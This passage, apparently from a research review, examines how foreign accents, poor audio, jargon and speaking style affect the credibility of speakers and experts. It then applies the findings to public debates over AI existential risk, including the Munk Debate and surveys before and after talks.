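Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl asked whether the effect also occurs among listeners who speak English as a foreign language. They played statements by six native and six non-native speakers to 121 students in Prague and Łódź, who rated the non-native speakers' statements as less true. British speakers' statements were rated most true, while ratings for American speakers fell between those for British and non-native speakers and did not differ reliably from those for Czech speakers. Czech listeners did not rate Czech speakers' statements as any truer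 than those of speakers with French, Arabic or Russian accents, although a Czech accent was presumably the easiest for them to follow. With three speakers in each group, it is hard to know whether the listeners were responding to accents or to individual voices.

Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete (2024), in *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?*, dealt with this problem by recording twenty Italians and twenty people from 16 other countries. Each of the sixty Italian listeners heard only native speakers or only foreign ones, so that the contrast would not draw attention to who was foreign. Each listener heard some statements twice, so the researchers could compare the effect of accent with that of repetition. The average truth ratings on a six-point scale were as follows.

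| | New statements | Repeated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Native accent | 3.58 | 4.17 |
| Foreign accent | 3.50 | 4.15 |

Repetition raised belief by about 0.6 points with either accent. The accent changed belief by at most 0.08 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance. Another group of listeners rated the foreign speakers lower on eight of eleven traits, including competence and honesty, but these impressions did not help predict the truth ratings. Stocker's participants also thought less of the foreign speakers without believing their statements less.

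Still, the design may have made a fluency effect hard to detect. As noted earlier, these effects tend to be larger when each person meets both easy and hard items, and here nobody could compare an easy accent with a hard one. With about thirty people per accent, the study could also have missed a small effect. And the listeners rated the foreign speakers as nearly as easy to understand as the native ones.

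| | Listeners | Native speakers | Foreign speakers | Did the foreign accent lower belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, no warning | 28 | 3 | 6 | Yes, by about 5% of the scale |
| Lev-Ari and Keysar, warned | 27 | 3 | 6 | Only heavy accents, by about 4% |
| Souza and Markman | 65 | 1 | 4 | No |
| Hanzlíková and Skarnitzl | 121 | 6 | 6 | Yes, but not clearly against American speakers |
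| Grabka and Lev-Ari | 220 | 6 | 8 | Yes, by 22% without practice and 14% with it |
| Barlow and colleagues | 216 | 6 | 8 | No |
| Lorenzoni and colleagues | 60 | 20 | 20 | No |

### Why a penalty might be hidden

A foreign accent could also make people more willing to believe a statement, which might cancel out the effect of the accent being harder to process. In an earlier experiment that Lorenzoni and colleagues describe, people read trivia statements that supposedly came from a native or a foreign speaker. Because participants read the statements, the accent couldn't make them harder to process, and participants believed the foreign speaker more. The researchers suggest that people expect a foreigner to know things that they themselves don't, so they give unfamiliar claims the benefit of the doubt.

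Truong and Weber (2024), in *Investigating the effect of nativeness and speaker age on the credibility of spoken sentences*, also found that German listeners believed trivia statements more when children aged 6 to 11 said them than when adult native speakers did. In another experiment, listeners believed adults with a foreign accent as much as they believed children. Children's speech is more variable than adults' and probably harder to process, although Truong and Weber did not measure this. If it is harder to process, listeners' goodwill towards the children outweighed the difficulty.

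When a study finds no penalty for a foreign accent, the effects of processing ease and goodwill may have cancelled out. This would reconcile many of the results, but it also makes the fluency account harder to test, because a penalty, no penalty or even a bonus would fit it. An informative study would have to measure ease and goodwill separately.

### Prejudice can make speech seem harder

Ease is also difficult to measure, because prejudice can affect it. *Comprehension under threat* (Shum, Tse and Wright, 2026) describes an experiment in which people heard the same recording of standard American English with a photograph of either an Asian or a white face. Those who saw the Asian face thought the speech was more accented and harder to understand. In another study the paper cites, university instructors with more negative attitudes to international students' language skills said that accented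 speech was harder to understand, yet they transcribed it about as accurately as other instructors did.

Shum and colleagues studied how listeners judge accented speakers in Hong Kong, where the local language is Cantonese and relations with mainland China are tense. They analysed ratings from 691 Cantonese-speaking students, each of whom heard eight speakers read the same passage. Students who felt more threatened by mainland Chinese people found Cantonese with a mainland accent harder to understand. They did not find native Cantonese or the mainland's own language, Putonghua, any harder to understand, so they were not simply hostile to every mainland voice. Students who found the accented speakers harder to understand also thought them less competent and less warm.

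The researchers measured everything in one session and asked about threat last, so they can't establish what caused what. But their results suggest that prejudice and fluency could work together, with prejudice making speech feel harder to understand and that difficulty then lowering listeners' judgments. Attitudes could also separately affect how hard a speaker seems to understand and how much a listener believes. This weakens one of the better pieces of evidence from Lev-Ari and Keysar's 2010 study, in which listeners believed speakers less when they rated them harder to understand. People who distrusted a speaker may have given worse ratings on both counts.

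Listeners' beliefs about accents may also affect how much it matters that a speaker is hard to understand. In *Essentialist beliefs about accented speakers moderate the effect of processing fluency* (Teló, O'Brien and Trofimovich, 2026), 192 people in Calgary listened to men answering a job interview question. Half the men were native English speakers and half were native Spanish speakers. Listeners rated the Spanish speakers as less employable and harder to understand, scoring them 63 on a 100-point scale for ease of understanding, compared with 85 for the English speakers. A speaker who was 10 points harder to understand scored about 4 points lower on employability. Once the researchers accounted for how easy the speakers were to understand, the strength of the accent no longer predicted employability.

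Afterwards, the listeners said how far they agreed that an accent reveals what a person is like and that people can get rid of their accents if they try. Those who agreed more found the speakers no harder to understand, but they penalised speakers more for being hard to understand. This fits the lay-theory account, because a listener who thinks that accents reveal character has a reason to blame the speaker for the effort of listening. However, the beliefs explained only about 1 percent of the variation in employability ratings, and the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, on data they had collected for another purpose.

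### Trust in the speaker and belief in the statement

Accents seem to affect judgments about a person, such as employability, more reliably than they affect belief in a statement. *Is Your Accent Right for the Job?* (Spence, Hornsey and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 139 effect sizes, reports that people see candidates with standard accents as more hireable. There appears to be no similar meta-analysis of truth ratings. Hiring is also a poor test of misattribution. A speaker's accent has no bearing on whether a claim about ants sleeping is true, but many jobs involve talking to people, so an interviewer who marks down a candidate for being hard to understand may be responding to something that matters for the job.

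Accents can affect trust even when they cause listeners little difficulty. In *The irrepressible influence of vocal stereotypes on trust* (Torre, White and colleagues, 2023), 83 British people played an investment game with simulated partners who spoke in one of four British accents. In each of 20 rounds, the player heard the partner speak and decided how much of a notional £8 to hand over. That amount was tripled, and the partner returned some of it. Generous partners always returned between 1 and 2.4 times the player's investment, while mean partners often returned less than the investment.

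Players invested £4.55 on average with partners who had the standard southern accent, and between £4.14 and £4.26 with partners who had other accents. The partner's behaviour mattered far more, with average investments of £6.14 for generous partners and £2.40 for mean ones. The effect of accent did not fade over the 20 rounds, even as players gained more evidence of each partner's behaviour. Difficulty understanding the accents probably doesn't explain the effect, since they were native accents and listeners can adapt even to a foreign accent within about a minute. Stereotypes about class and region are a better explanation. When the players later rated voices for trustworthiness, they gave native speakers 4.38 out of 7 and foreign speakers 4.18, and some native accents scored below some foreign ones.

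Comparing regional accents is also a way to test whether ease of processing or prestige explains how people judge information. In *From accent to content* (2025), González-Martín, Berd-Gómez and colleagues played invented news items to 159 listeners from Madrid and the Canary Islands, in both regions' accents. If ease of processing were responsible, each group should have found the news more credible in its own accent. If prestige were responsible, both groups should have favoured the Madrid accent, the national standard. Both slightly favoured the Madrid accent, so the Canarian listeners found news slightly less credible in their own accent.

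The evidence that accents change how people see a speaker is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a foreign accent makes a statement less believable. Of the three studies that found foreign accents make statements less believable, two share an author, and the larger of those two failed a close replication. A small effect remains possible, especially for heavy accents that listeners struggle to follow. Any effect is probably closer to the 5 percent of the scale that Lev-Ari and Keysar first reported than to the 22 percent in the later study.

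## How sound quality, wording and delivery change the standing of experts

Poor sound is a cleaner test of ease of processing than a foreign accent, because it usually comes from the microphone, room or internet connection rather than the speaker. Researchers can also use it to study judgments of real experts, by degrading recordings of working scientists.

### Scientists and witnesses in poor sound

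Newman and Schwarz took two conference talks from YouTube, one on engineering and one on physics, and cut them to two or three minutes. When the sound was poor, viewers liked the speaker less, thought the talk was worse, and doubted the speaker's intelligence and the importance of the research. In a second experiment, described in USC's *The soundness of science depends on the audio quality* (2018), 99 other people heard radio interviews with a geneticist and a physicist from the American programme *Science Friday*. Again, the scientists and their research lost credibility when the sound was poor.

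It is hard to tell why poor sound lowered the ratings, because they all fell together. Listeners may have taken the difficulty of listening as a sign of weak research. But bad sound is also irritating, and people who liked a speaker less because of it may have rated everything else lower too. Or they may have missed some of the words. Each experiment also used only two recordings.

Bild, Redman and colleagues (2021), in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, checked whether people had missed anything important. In their first experiment, people listened to two boys, one describing a trip to the cinema and the other a visit to the doctor. One recording was clear and the other had an echo. Listeners rated the echoing recording 2.0 out of 5 for ease of understanding, against 4.1 for the clear one. But they rated the boy in the echoing recording only slightly less credible, reliable and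 trustworthy, at 3.7 against 4.1 (d = 0.32). These ratings exclude the fifth of participants who could not say what one or both boys had talked about.

In a second experiment, people remembered less of the testimony when it had an echo (d = 0.44). Bild and colleagues suggest that listeners paid less attention to a witness who seemed less credible. Their evidence is that the echo reduced memory much more when it was in the first recording, before people knew that a memory test would follow. But knowing about the test by the second recording could produce the same pattern if it helped people remember any recording, clear or not.

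The third experiment is more informative because it checked what participants had understood. They read about a driver who had hit a child outside a school, then heard a witness for each side say how far the car had been from the child. One witness's audio was clear and the other's had an echo. Of the 205 participants, 118 correctly reported both distances. These participants still trusted the witness with the echo less (d = 0.55), and their judgments of the driver's guilt moved towards the account they had heard clearly. They had understood the crucial fact from both witnesses, so missed words probably do not explain the result. Both were eyewitnesses, though, and people may judge an expert's testimony differently.

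### Job candidates and a failed replication

The largest set of experiments on sound quality is in *Superficial auditory (dis)fluency biases higher-level social judgment* (Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl, 2025). In six experiments, over 5,100 people heard short passages in clear sound or in the tinny sound of a cheap computer microphone. The speakers posed as job applicants, potential romantic partners or people describing a car accident, according to Scientific American's *To Win Trust and Admiration, Fix Your Microphone*. Some listeners wrote down what they heard, which confirmed that the distortion did not hide the words. Listeners judged people with tinny sound to be less hireable, datable, credible and intelligent.

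The effect also appeared when an obviously artificial voice read the text, even though listeners could learn nothing from the sound about how the applicant speaks. A listener might still think an applicant careless for sending in a poor recording.

Barnstone (2025), in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment*, repeated part of this work at Stanford after publishing a plan for the study. Participants heard one of the original recordings, a statement of under half a minute from someone applying to be a senior sales manager, and rated on a 100-point scale how likely they would be to hire the person. Barnstone analysed the ratings of 217 of the 248 participants. The average was 68.4 for the clear recordings and 66.5 for the tinny ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table shows the effects of tinny sound in the original experiments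 and the replication.

| | People | Voice | Judgment | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, experiment 1 | 600 | Human | Hireability | 0.35 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, experiment 4 | 1,200 | Computer | Hireability | 0.43 |
| Walter-Terrill and colleagues, experiment 5 | 1,200 | Computer | Intelligence | 0.20 |
| Barnstone | 217 | Both | Hireability | 0.14 |
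| Barnstone | 217 | Both | Intelligence | 0.07 |

A replication of this size is only weak evidence against the original. The 95 percent confidence interval for hireability runs from about −0.13 to 0.41, which is compatible with no effect and with the original effect for human voices, and only just excludes the original effect for computer voices. Barnstone chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.43. If the true effect were 0.35, a study of 217 people would miss it about a quarter of the time. The average d across the two original experiments on hireability, weighted by number of people, is 0.40, and adding the replication lowers it only to about 0.38. But the original estimates may be too high, since published effects often shrink when other researchers repeat the work.

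The replication is more useful as evidence about the mechanism. Participants said they understood less of the tinny recordings, rating their understanding at 92 out of 100, against 97 for the clear ones (d = 0.63). So the distortion made listening harder, but it hardly changed their opinion of the applicant. They cared much more about whether the voice was human, rating human voices 74 for hireability and computer voices 59.

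Schütze, Biberger and Reber (2026) also found the effect in *Subjective and Objective Employability for Degraded Speech in Video-Mediated Job Interviews*. They translated the sales manager's statement into German, wrote ten variations on it and had 27 AI-generated characters deliver them on video. Their 299 participants each saw videos with high, medium and low sound quality. Low quality lowered a candidate's rating by 6.4 points out of 100 compared with high quality, close to the 7.5 points that Walter-Terrill and colleagues had found with a human voice. Medium quality did not lower ratings. The medium recordings scored 4.7 out of 5 on an automatic measure of sound quality and the low ones 2.1, so ordinary compression probably does a speaker no harm, and ratings seem to fall only when the sound is noticeably bad.

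These results don't prove that ease of processing is responsible. The distortions in both studies of job candidates removed low frequencies, which makes a voice sound thin, and listeners may prefer a fuller voice however easy the words are to follow. That preference can't explain the results with echoes. Schütze and colleagues also cite experiments by Brucks and colleagues, who found that glitches in video calls harm people's impressions of each other because the glitches feel uncanny. Dislike is a less likely explanation for the hiring results, because in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, poor picture and sound lowered hireability (d = 0.44) but had no clear effect on how much people liked the candidates.

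Nadine Lavan, a psychologist who was not involved in the original experiments, told Scientific American that job applicants usually answer questions rather than read out a statement. Employers also have more at stake and more to consider than a participant rating a speaker on a slider after half a minute of speech.

### Long words and technical language

An expert can also be hard to follow because of the words they choose. For a 2006 paper on needlessly long words, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer replaced many of the words in graduate school application essays with longer synonyms. Readers were less willing to admit the applicants whose essays had the longer words. Those essays may really have been worse, since swapping in words from a thesaurus can make a text clumsy or wrong. But Oppenheimer also simplified the abstract of a dissertation, and readers then thought its author more intelligent.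 Readers also thought less of Descartes when they read the more complicated of two published translations of a passage, whether or not they knew he had written it.

How hard people found the texts to read statistically helped explain these judgments. Changing only the print gave more direct evidence. Readers judged an author less intelligent when the font was hard to read. When the text came from a printer that was obviously low on toner, they judged the author more intelligent than when the print was normal. This fits the misattribution account, since readers could see where the difficulty came from and seem to have overcorrected for it.

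Jargon from an expert is a different case because it can also be a sign of knowledge. Harville (2016), in *Tone on Trial*, gave 50 students a transcript of an accounting expert testifying against auditors accused of negligence. Some read a technical version and others a conversational one. The table shows their average ratings on seven-point scales.

| | Technical | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
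| Credibility | 4.97 | 4.49 |
| Likeability | 3.96 | 4.13 |
| Persuasiveness | 5.08 | 4.76 |
| Agreement that the auditors were liable | 4.35 | 4.24 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and with 50 people the study could reliably detect only very large ones. The credibility ratings still point away from the fluency account, because the students rated the technical witness slightly more credible (p = 0.07). They were mostly final-year accounting majors, so they may not have found the jargon hard. The ratings also suggest that jargon could make an expert seem both more credible and less likeable, and a single overall rating would then hide both effects.

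Difficult testimony may also lead jurors to rely more on an expert's credentials, because they can't follow the argument itself. In a 1996 experiment that Harville summarises, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel varied the complexity of a scientific expert's testimony and the expert's credentials. Mock jurors took account of the credentials when the testimony was full of medical jargon, but not when it was in plain language.

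### Lively lecturers and confident witnesses

The best-known demonstration that delivery can outweigh content is the "Dr. Fox" lecture, which Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly described in 1973. They hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him lecture to psychiatrists, psychologists and social workers. He was warm, lively and funny, but the lecture was full of contradictions, invented words and sentences that did not follow from each other. The audience rated the lecture mostly favourably, as did two other groups who watched a recording.

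The study had no comparison group, such as one that heard the same nonsense from a dull speaker or from one without an impressive introduction, so the ratings could have been due to delivery, false credentials or politeness. Ware and Reed Williams later separated delivery from content by filming the actor giving lectures with more or less information, in a lively or flat manner. Students preferred the lively lectures, and when the delivery was lively, the amount of information made little difference to their ratings. In 1982, Abrami, Leventhal and Perry reviewed such experiments and found that liveliness had a large effect on ratings and a small one on how much students learned, while the reverse was true for the amount of content.

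In 2014, Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to new groups of students, who also rated it favourably. But when they asked the students directly whether they had learned anything, most did not think they had. The students enjoyed the lecture but were not fooled by it. A favourable rating can therefore mean only that people liked a talk, so researchers need to ask them separately whether they believed it.

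Liveliness is also different from ease of processing, since a joke or a warm manner can make a speaker more likeable without making the argument easier to follow. A 2013 experiment by Shana Carpenter and colleagues came closer to varying ease. An instructor gave the same short explanation of calico cats' colouring either smoothly and with eye contact or haltingly, hunched over notes. Students who saw the smooth version predicted they would remember much more than the other students predicted, but the two groups remembered about the same amount. The instructor probably also seemed better prepared and more confident in the smooth version, so ease of processing may not explain the difference in predictions.

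Confidence also affects an expert's credibility, but more is not always better. Psychiatric News' *Jurors Reveal Which Experts They're Most Apt to Believe* describes an experiment by Robert Cramer and colleagues, funded by the American Society of Trial Consultants. Two actors played a psychological expert who testified that a convicted murderer was likely to be violent again. About 300 students watched one of three versions. In the low-confidence version, the expert's voice quivered, and he hesitated and kept saying "you know". In the medium version, he spoke steadily and said he was "reasonably certain". In the high version, he leaned forward, spoke loudly and fast, and said he was "certain".

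The students found the medium version most credible, the high version slightly less so and the low version much less so. But they thought the expert was about equally confident in the medium and high versions, so a difference in *perceived* confidence can't explain why they found the medium one more credible. They also thought him equally knowledgeable in both, but they liked and trusted him less in the high version because he was loud and absolute.

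The low version may have done poorly partly because broken sentences are harder to follow. The researchers did not measure ease of processing, though, and a nervous expert also gives listeners a reason to wonder how sure he is. Trust and perceived knowledge predicted how likely the students said they were to recommend the death penalty, while likeability and perceived confidence did not improve the prediction. Witnesses who make themselves more likeable may therefore gain less influence than they expect.

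### Accents that helped the speaker

A foreign accent has sometimes made testimony more credible, which suggests that difficulty does not always lower credibility. In *Interpreting accent in the courtroom*, Hale and colleagues (2011) played mock jurors testimony from a witness who spoke through an interpreter. Jurors thought the witness more credible, honest, trustworthy and persuasive when the interpreter had a foreign accent. Earlier research on witnesses' own accents had suggested the opposite, and Hale and colleagues discuss limitations in their method and call for further studies. Jurors may also understand an interpreter's accent differently from a witness's own, for instance as a sign that the interpreter really knows the witness's language.

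Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, also found an advantage for a foreign accent. About 1,000 people in Britain watched an AI-generated woman say, in either a British or an Indian accent, that she had seen a local politician flee the scene of a car crash. Those who heard the Indian accent thought the politician more likely to be guilty and the information more reliable. The effect on judgments of guilt was small, equivalent to a d of about 0.2.

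Spearing and colleagues suspect that British viewers were better at noticing the artificial voice when its accent was familiar. Viewers did think the British-accented video more likely to be fake. Among viewers not warned about deepfakes, suspicion was also more closely linked to doubts about the politician's guilt with the British accent (r = −0.24) than with the Indian one (r = −0.10), but with about 250 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. If this explanation is right, familiarity with an accent can reduce belief by making flaws easier to hear. The study does not test the fluency account directly because it did not measure how hard either accent was to follow. Its result also may not apply to real speakers.

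### How presentation compares with credentials

An expert's qualifications are a better reason to believe them than good sound quality, so one might expect qualifications to have a much larger effect. In *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026) gave all participants the same text, which claimed that nature-based measures alone can prevent natural disasters, but varied the description of its author.

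In the first study, 203 people recruited through a university mailing list read that the author was either a long-standing academic or someone who had become interested after a flood in their hometown. They rated the academic's expertise 6.0 out of 7 and the other author's 3.5, but rated the credibility of the text 4.9 and 4.5 respectively, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In a second study, with 182 people of more varied age and education, the author's expertise had no detectable effect on the credibility of the text.

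The researchers suspected they had mixed up two kinds of expertise, since even the less qualified author had lived through a flood. In a third study, with 206 people, they varied academic background and personal experience separately. An academic background raised the text's credibility by about half a point on the seven-point scale, while personal experience of flooding and flood prevention made no detectable difference.

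Academic credentials had an effect of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in two studies and none in another, while bad sound had effects of roughly 0.1 to 0.6. The comparison is rough because Ulsperger and colleagues asked whether people believed a text, whereas participants in most of the sound experiments rated a speaker, and accents affect ratings of speakers more reliably than they affect belief. Each participant in the witness experiments also heard both good and bad sound, which tends to make fluency effects larger, while each of Ulsperger's readers saw only one author.

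Information about a speaker's character can matter far more than either. In a second experiment, Spearing and colleagues introduced the woman in the British-accented video either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The choice of introduction changed judgments of the politician's guilt by the equivalent of a d of about 0.7, more than three times the effect of accent in their first experiment. However, a fraud conviction is a reason to doubt someone's honesty as well as their competence.

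None of these experiments varied both sound quality and credentials, so they don't show whether a strong reputation protects an expert from the effects of poor audio. The 1996 jury experiment suggests that credentials matter more when the content is hard to understand. The same might be true when the sound is hard to understand. If so, poor audio would do the most harm to experts the audience has never heard of.

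## What is known about delivery and credibility in debates over AI risk

Researchers have measured how talks, videos and articles about AI risk change people's views. But none of the studies below varied a speaker's accent, sound quality or fluency while keeping the argument the same, so the evidence on delivery is indirect. Most of this evidence concerns existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently leave people powerless.

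Ease of processing plausibly matters in debates over AI risk, because few listeners can check claims about machines that nobody has built yet.

### The Munk Debate

In June 2023, Munk Debates, a series held in Toronto, asked an audience whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that it does not. Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience said yes and 33 percent said no, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The side that gains votes wins, and LeCun and Mitchell won.

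Accounts of the margin differ. The organiser's page, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), gives a swing of three points. A blog post, Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D*, gives four, and a figure shown at the end of the video implied six. Three is the best figure because it comes from the people who counted the votes. The four may come from rounding. For example, a fall from 66.6 to 63.4 percent is a swing of 3.2 points, but the percentages round to 67 and 63, which differ by four.

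Six days after the debate, Munk Debates (2023) posted a notice that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. That figure is a swing, the share of people who switched one way minus the share who switched the other way, so many more may have changed their minds.

The final vote was also unreliable. The voting page failed to load in the hall, so the organisers asked people to vote by email afterwards. Viewers who discussed the result did not know how many had replied. If 500 randomly chosen members of a large audience had voted, sampling error alone could have moved the result by about four points in either direction. People who replied may also have differed from those who didn't.

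Even if the three-point swing was accurate, it would not show that LeCun and Mitchell were more persuasive. A commenter on an online forum pointed out that the larger side has more people to lose. Suppose 9 percent of each side switched. The motion would lose about 6 of its 67 points and gain about 3 of the other side's 33, a net loss of three points, although both sides had persuaded the same share of their opponents. The swing was also only half the median of six points across the 33 Munk Debates with a recorded result up to November 2026.

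Viewers nevertheless looked for explanations. One, who agreed with Bengio and Tegmark, thought they had much stronger arguments but that newcomers would have found these hard to grasp, while almost everyone already knew Mitchell's point that people have always been afraid of new technology. This is close to a fluency explanation, in which familiar ideas are more persuasive than unfamiliar ones. The viewer also speculated that Mitchell's dismissal of the risk had made LeCun seem moderate.

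Other viewers thought the arguments themselves explained the result. One who was sceptical of AI risk felt that LeCun had made many good arguments, while Tegmark had relied on unsupported speculation and appeals to authority. The same viewer also complained that Tegmark had used terms such as "alignment" in ways outsiders would not understand. Another viewer found Tegmark less eloquent than the other three, and added that eloquence did not affect whether a view was true but did affect how legitimate it seemed.

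Accent alone cannot explain which side the audience believed, because Bengio and LeCun are both native French speakers and were on opposite sides. They also shared a Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, so a difference in credentials is an unlikely explanation too. But Bengio's partner, Tegmark, grew up in Sweden and LeCun's partner, Mitchell, grew up in the United States, so accent could still have made some difference.

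One vote cannot separate these explanations, because the speakers differed in their arguments, manner, reputation and voice. Voters may also have understood the question differently. LeCun argued that there was no existential threat because engineers would prevent it, while Bengio and Tegmark argued that people had to acknowledge the threat to prevent it. A listener could accept both points and vote either way.

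### How much a talk or an article changes people's views

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the same people at Harvard before and after an evening event in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

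About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the survey both before and after. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, or from 50 to 70 percent if each range counts as its midpoint. This overstates the change, since the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 percent and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The table, which leaves out the one person who had heard nothing about the subject, shows that newcomers changed their answers most.

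| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their views most because the arguments were new to them. A fluency account predicts the same pattern, because people who know little about a topic have less knowledge to weigh against their impression of the speaker.

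People also became more confident in their estimates, especially the newcomers. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. This is weak evidence, since students who watched the smooth explanation of calico cats also felt surer of what they had learned without having learned more. The audience had also chosen to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers.

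The Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to raise public awareness of existential risks, measured how news articles and videos affected people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Across ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, the average estimate rose from 13.5 percent to 20.3 percent. Videos had a larger effect than articles, but they also differed in content, so the larger effect may not be due to delivery.

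Readers of the results disagreed about why a CNN video had done so well. One credited Stephen Hawking's reputation as a genius. Another replied that the video was mostly an interview with the documentary filmmaker James Barrat, and that an article mainly about Hawking had not done especially well. This reader thought Barrat's very smooth presentation might be the reason. The data don't show which explanation is right, because nobody tested a version of the interview in which Barrat spoke less smoothly.

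Neither study had a comparison group that received an unrelated message, so some of the rise may have come from asking people about AI risk twice. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rough poll that included such a group. AI Impacts, a research organization, asked Americans for the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and asked again. Ten arguments were about AI risk. The eleventh, introduced in the same way, was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production.

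In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate of the risk, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The arguments about risk raised the average by about 1.3 points. The music argument was third worst at raising estimates but third best in how compelling people rated it. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26 percent to zero. People can evidently call an argument compelling without being persuaded by it, much as students enjoyed the Dr. Fox lecture without thinking they had learned anything.

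Small changes in format can also alter the results of such polls. In the first version of this poll, each argument appeared with counterarguments below it, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. An experiment on delivery would have to keep such details the same for everyone.

### Wording, content and messenger

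Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating presentation in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* by changing the wording of articles while keeping their substance. One version of a passage said that nobody fully understands how AI models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants read seven or eight pages of such material, about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products, and answered questions about AI before and after. The analysis covered 815 people, including 97 in a separate group who read unedited excerpts warning of catastrophic risks.

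The human-like wording made almost no difference. For the two kinds of AI system combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. The warnings themselves did make readers more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The data on testing were about 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to existential risk.

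Hou and colleagues suggest that readers may respond more to a text's substance than to its style. The comparison is uneven, though, because the edited articles differed in phrasing, whereas the warnings were entirely different texts. Human-like wording is also only one aspect of style, and it probably does little to make a passage easier or harder to read. Poor writing or bad sound might have more effect.

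Content also mattered more than the messenger in an experiment on the environmental effects of AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either no message or a short text from a scientist or a journalist. The text presented AI as either good or bad for the environment. Participants then rated AI's environmental impact from −100 to 100. The table shows how each text changed the average rating compared with no message.

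| | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Positive message | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative message | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The messenger affected only one of the many outcomes measured, people's preference for a fridge with AI features. With so many comparisons, one result could easily be due to chance. However, the journalist was reporting on scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority behind them. People in the experiment did not need to hear from the scientist directly, but they might not have believed the same claims from someone with no expertise behind them. Because people read the messages, the experiment also cannot show how they would react to either messenger's voice.

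Specialists may be harder to persuade in any of these ways. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. Each was randomly assigned one of four texts, including an excerpt by the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. None of the texts clearly changed participants' views. Participants found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but the differences between texts were not statistically significant. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only large effects. The texts also differed in both author and argument, so the survey could not separate the effects of the two.

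### Disputes over spokespeople

People who worry about AI risk often argue about who should represent them. In a forum post, one critic asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote with Soares the book on which the Harvard talk was based, to stop making public appearances. The critic thought that the steampunk-inspired outfit Yudkowsky wore in an online debate, his few formal credentials and what the critic considered his lack of charisma made the cause look fringe. As evidence, the critic cited a discussion board poll in which 300 of 571 people said that others should not take Yudkowsky seriously.

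Several readers disagreed. One thought that winning over nearly half the respondents was a good result for someone with such an alarming message, and rated Yudkowsky an above-average speaker. Another suspected that audiences have grown tired of polished professionals and may trust an informal speaker more, but admitted they had no proof. A third compared AI safety with the free software movement, which had both conventional and eccentric advocates, and argued that each kind can reach people the other can't.

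These are opinions, and the poll does not show whether they are correct. Its respondents chose to take part, and it included no questions about clothes or speaking style and no comparison of Yudkowsky with anyone else. An unusual outfit is also a poor example of disfluency because it does not make a speaker's words harder to understand.

Complaints about clarity are different, because a clear explanation is a merit. After the Munk Debate, one viewer who wanted the public to take the risk seriously complained that Bengio and Tegmark had never explained step by step how AI could lead to extinction. Another commenter replied that describing a particular scenario is risky because opponents will find flaws in it. A third asked what the alternative was, arguing that it is unconvincing to say only that a very intelligent AI will find a way.

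The third commenter has a point. If an argument is hard to follow because it is missing a step, that is a good reason to doubt it, which isn't true if the cause is a bad microphone.

But an argument that is easy to understand can also be weak. The viewer who thought newcomers would struggle with Bengio and Tegmark's case dismissed Mitchell's point about past fears as a rule of thumb. Another reader replied that Tegmark had also used a simple historical trend, the growing power of weapons from sticks to bombs. This reader thought both points were weak evidence that prepared the audience for more detailed arguments. Both are easy to understand, but neither is much evidence about whether AI in particular is dangerous.

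### An experiment that could separate delivery from argument

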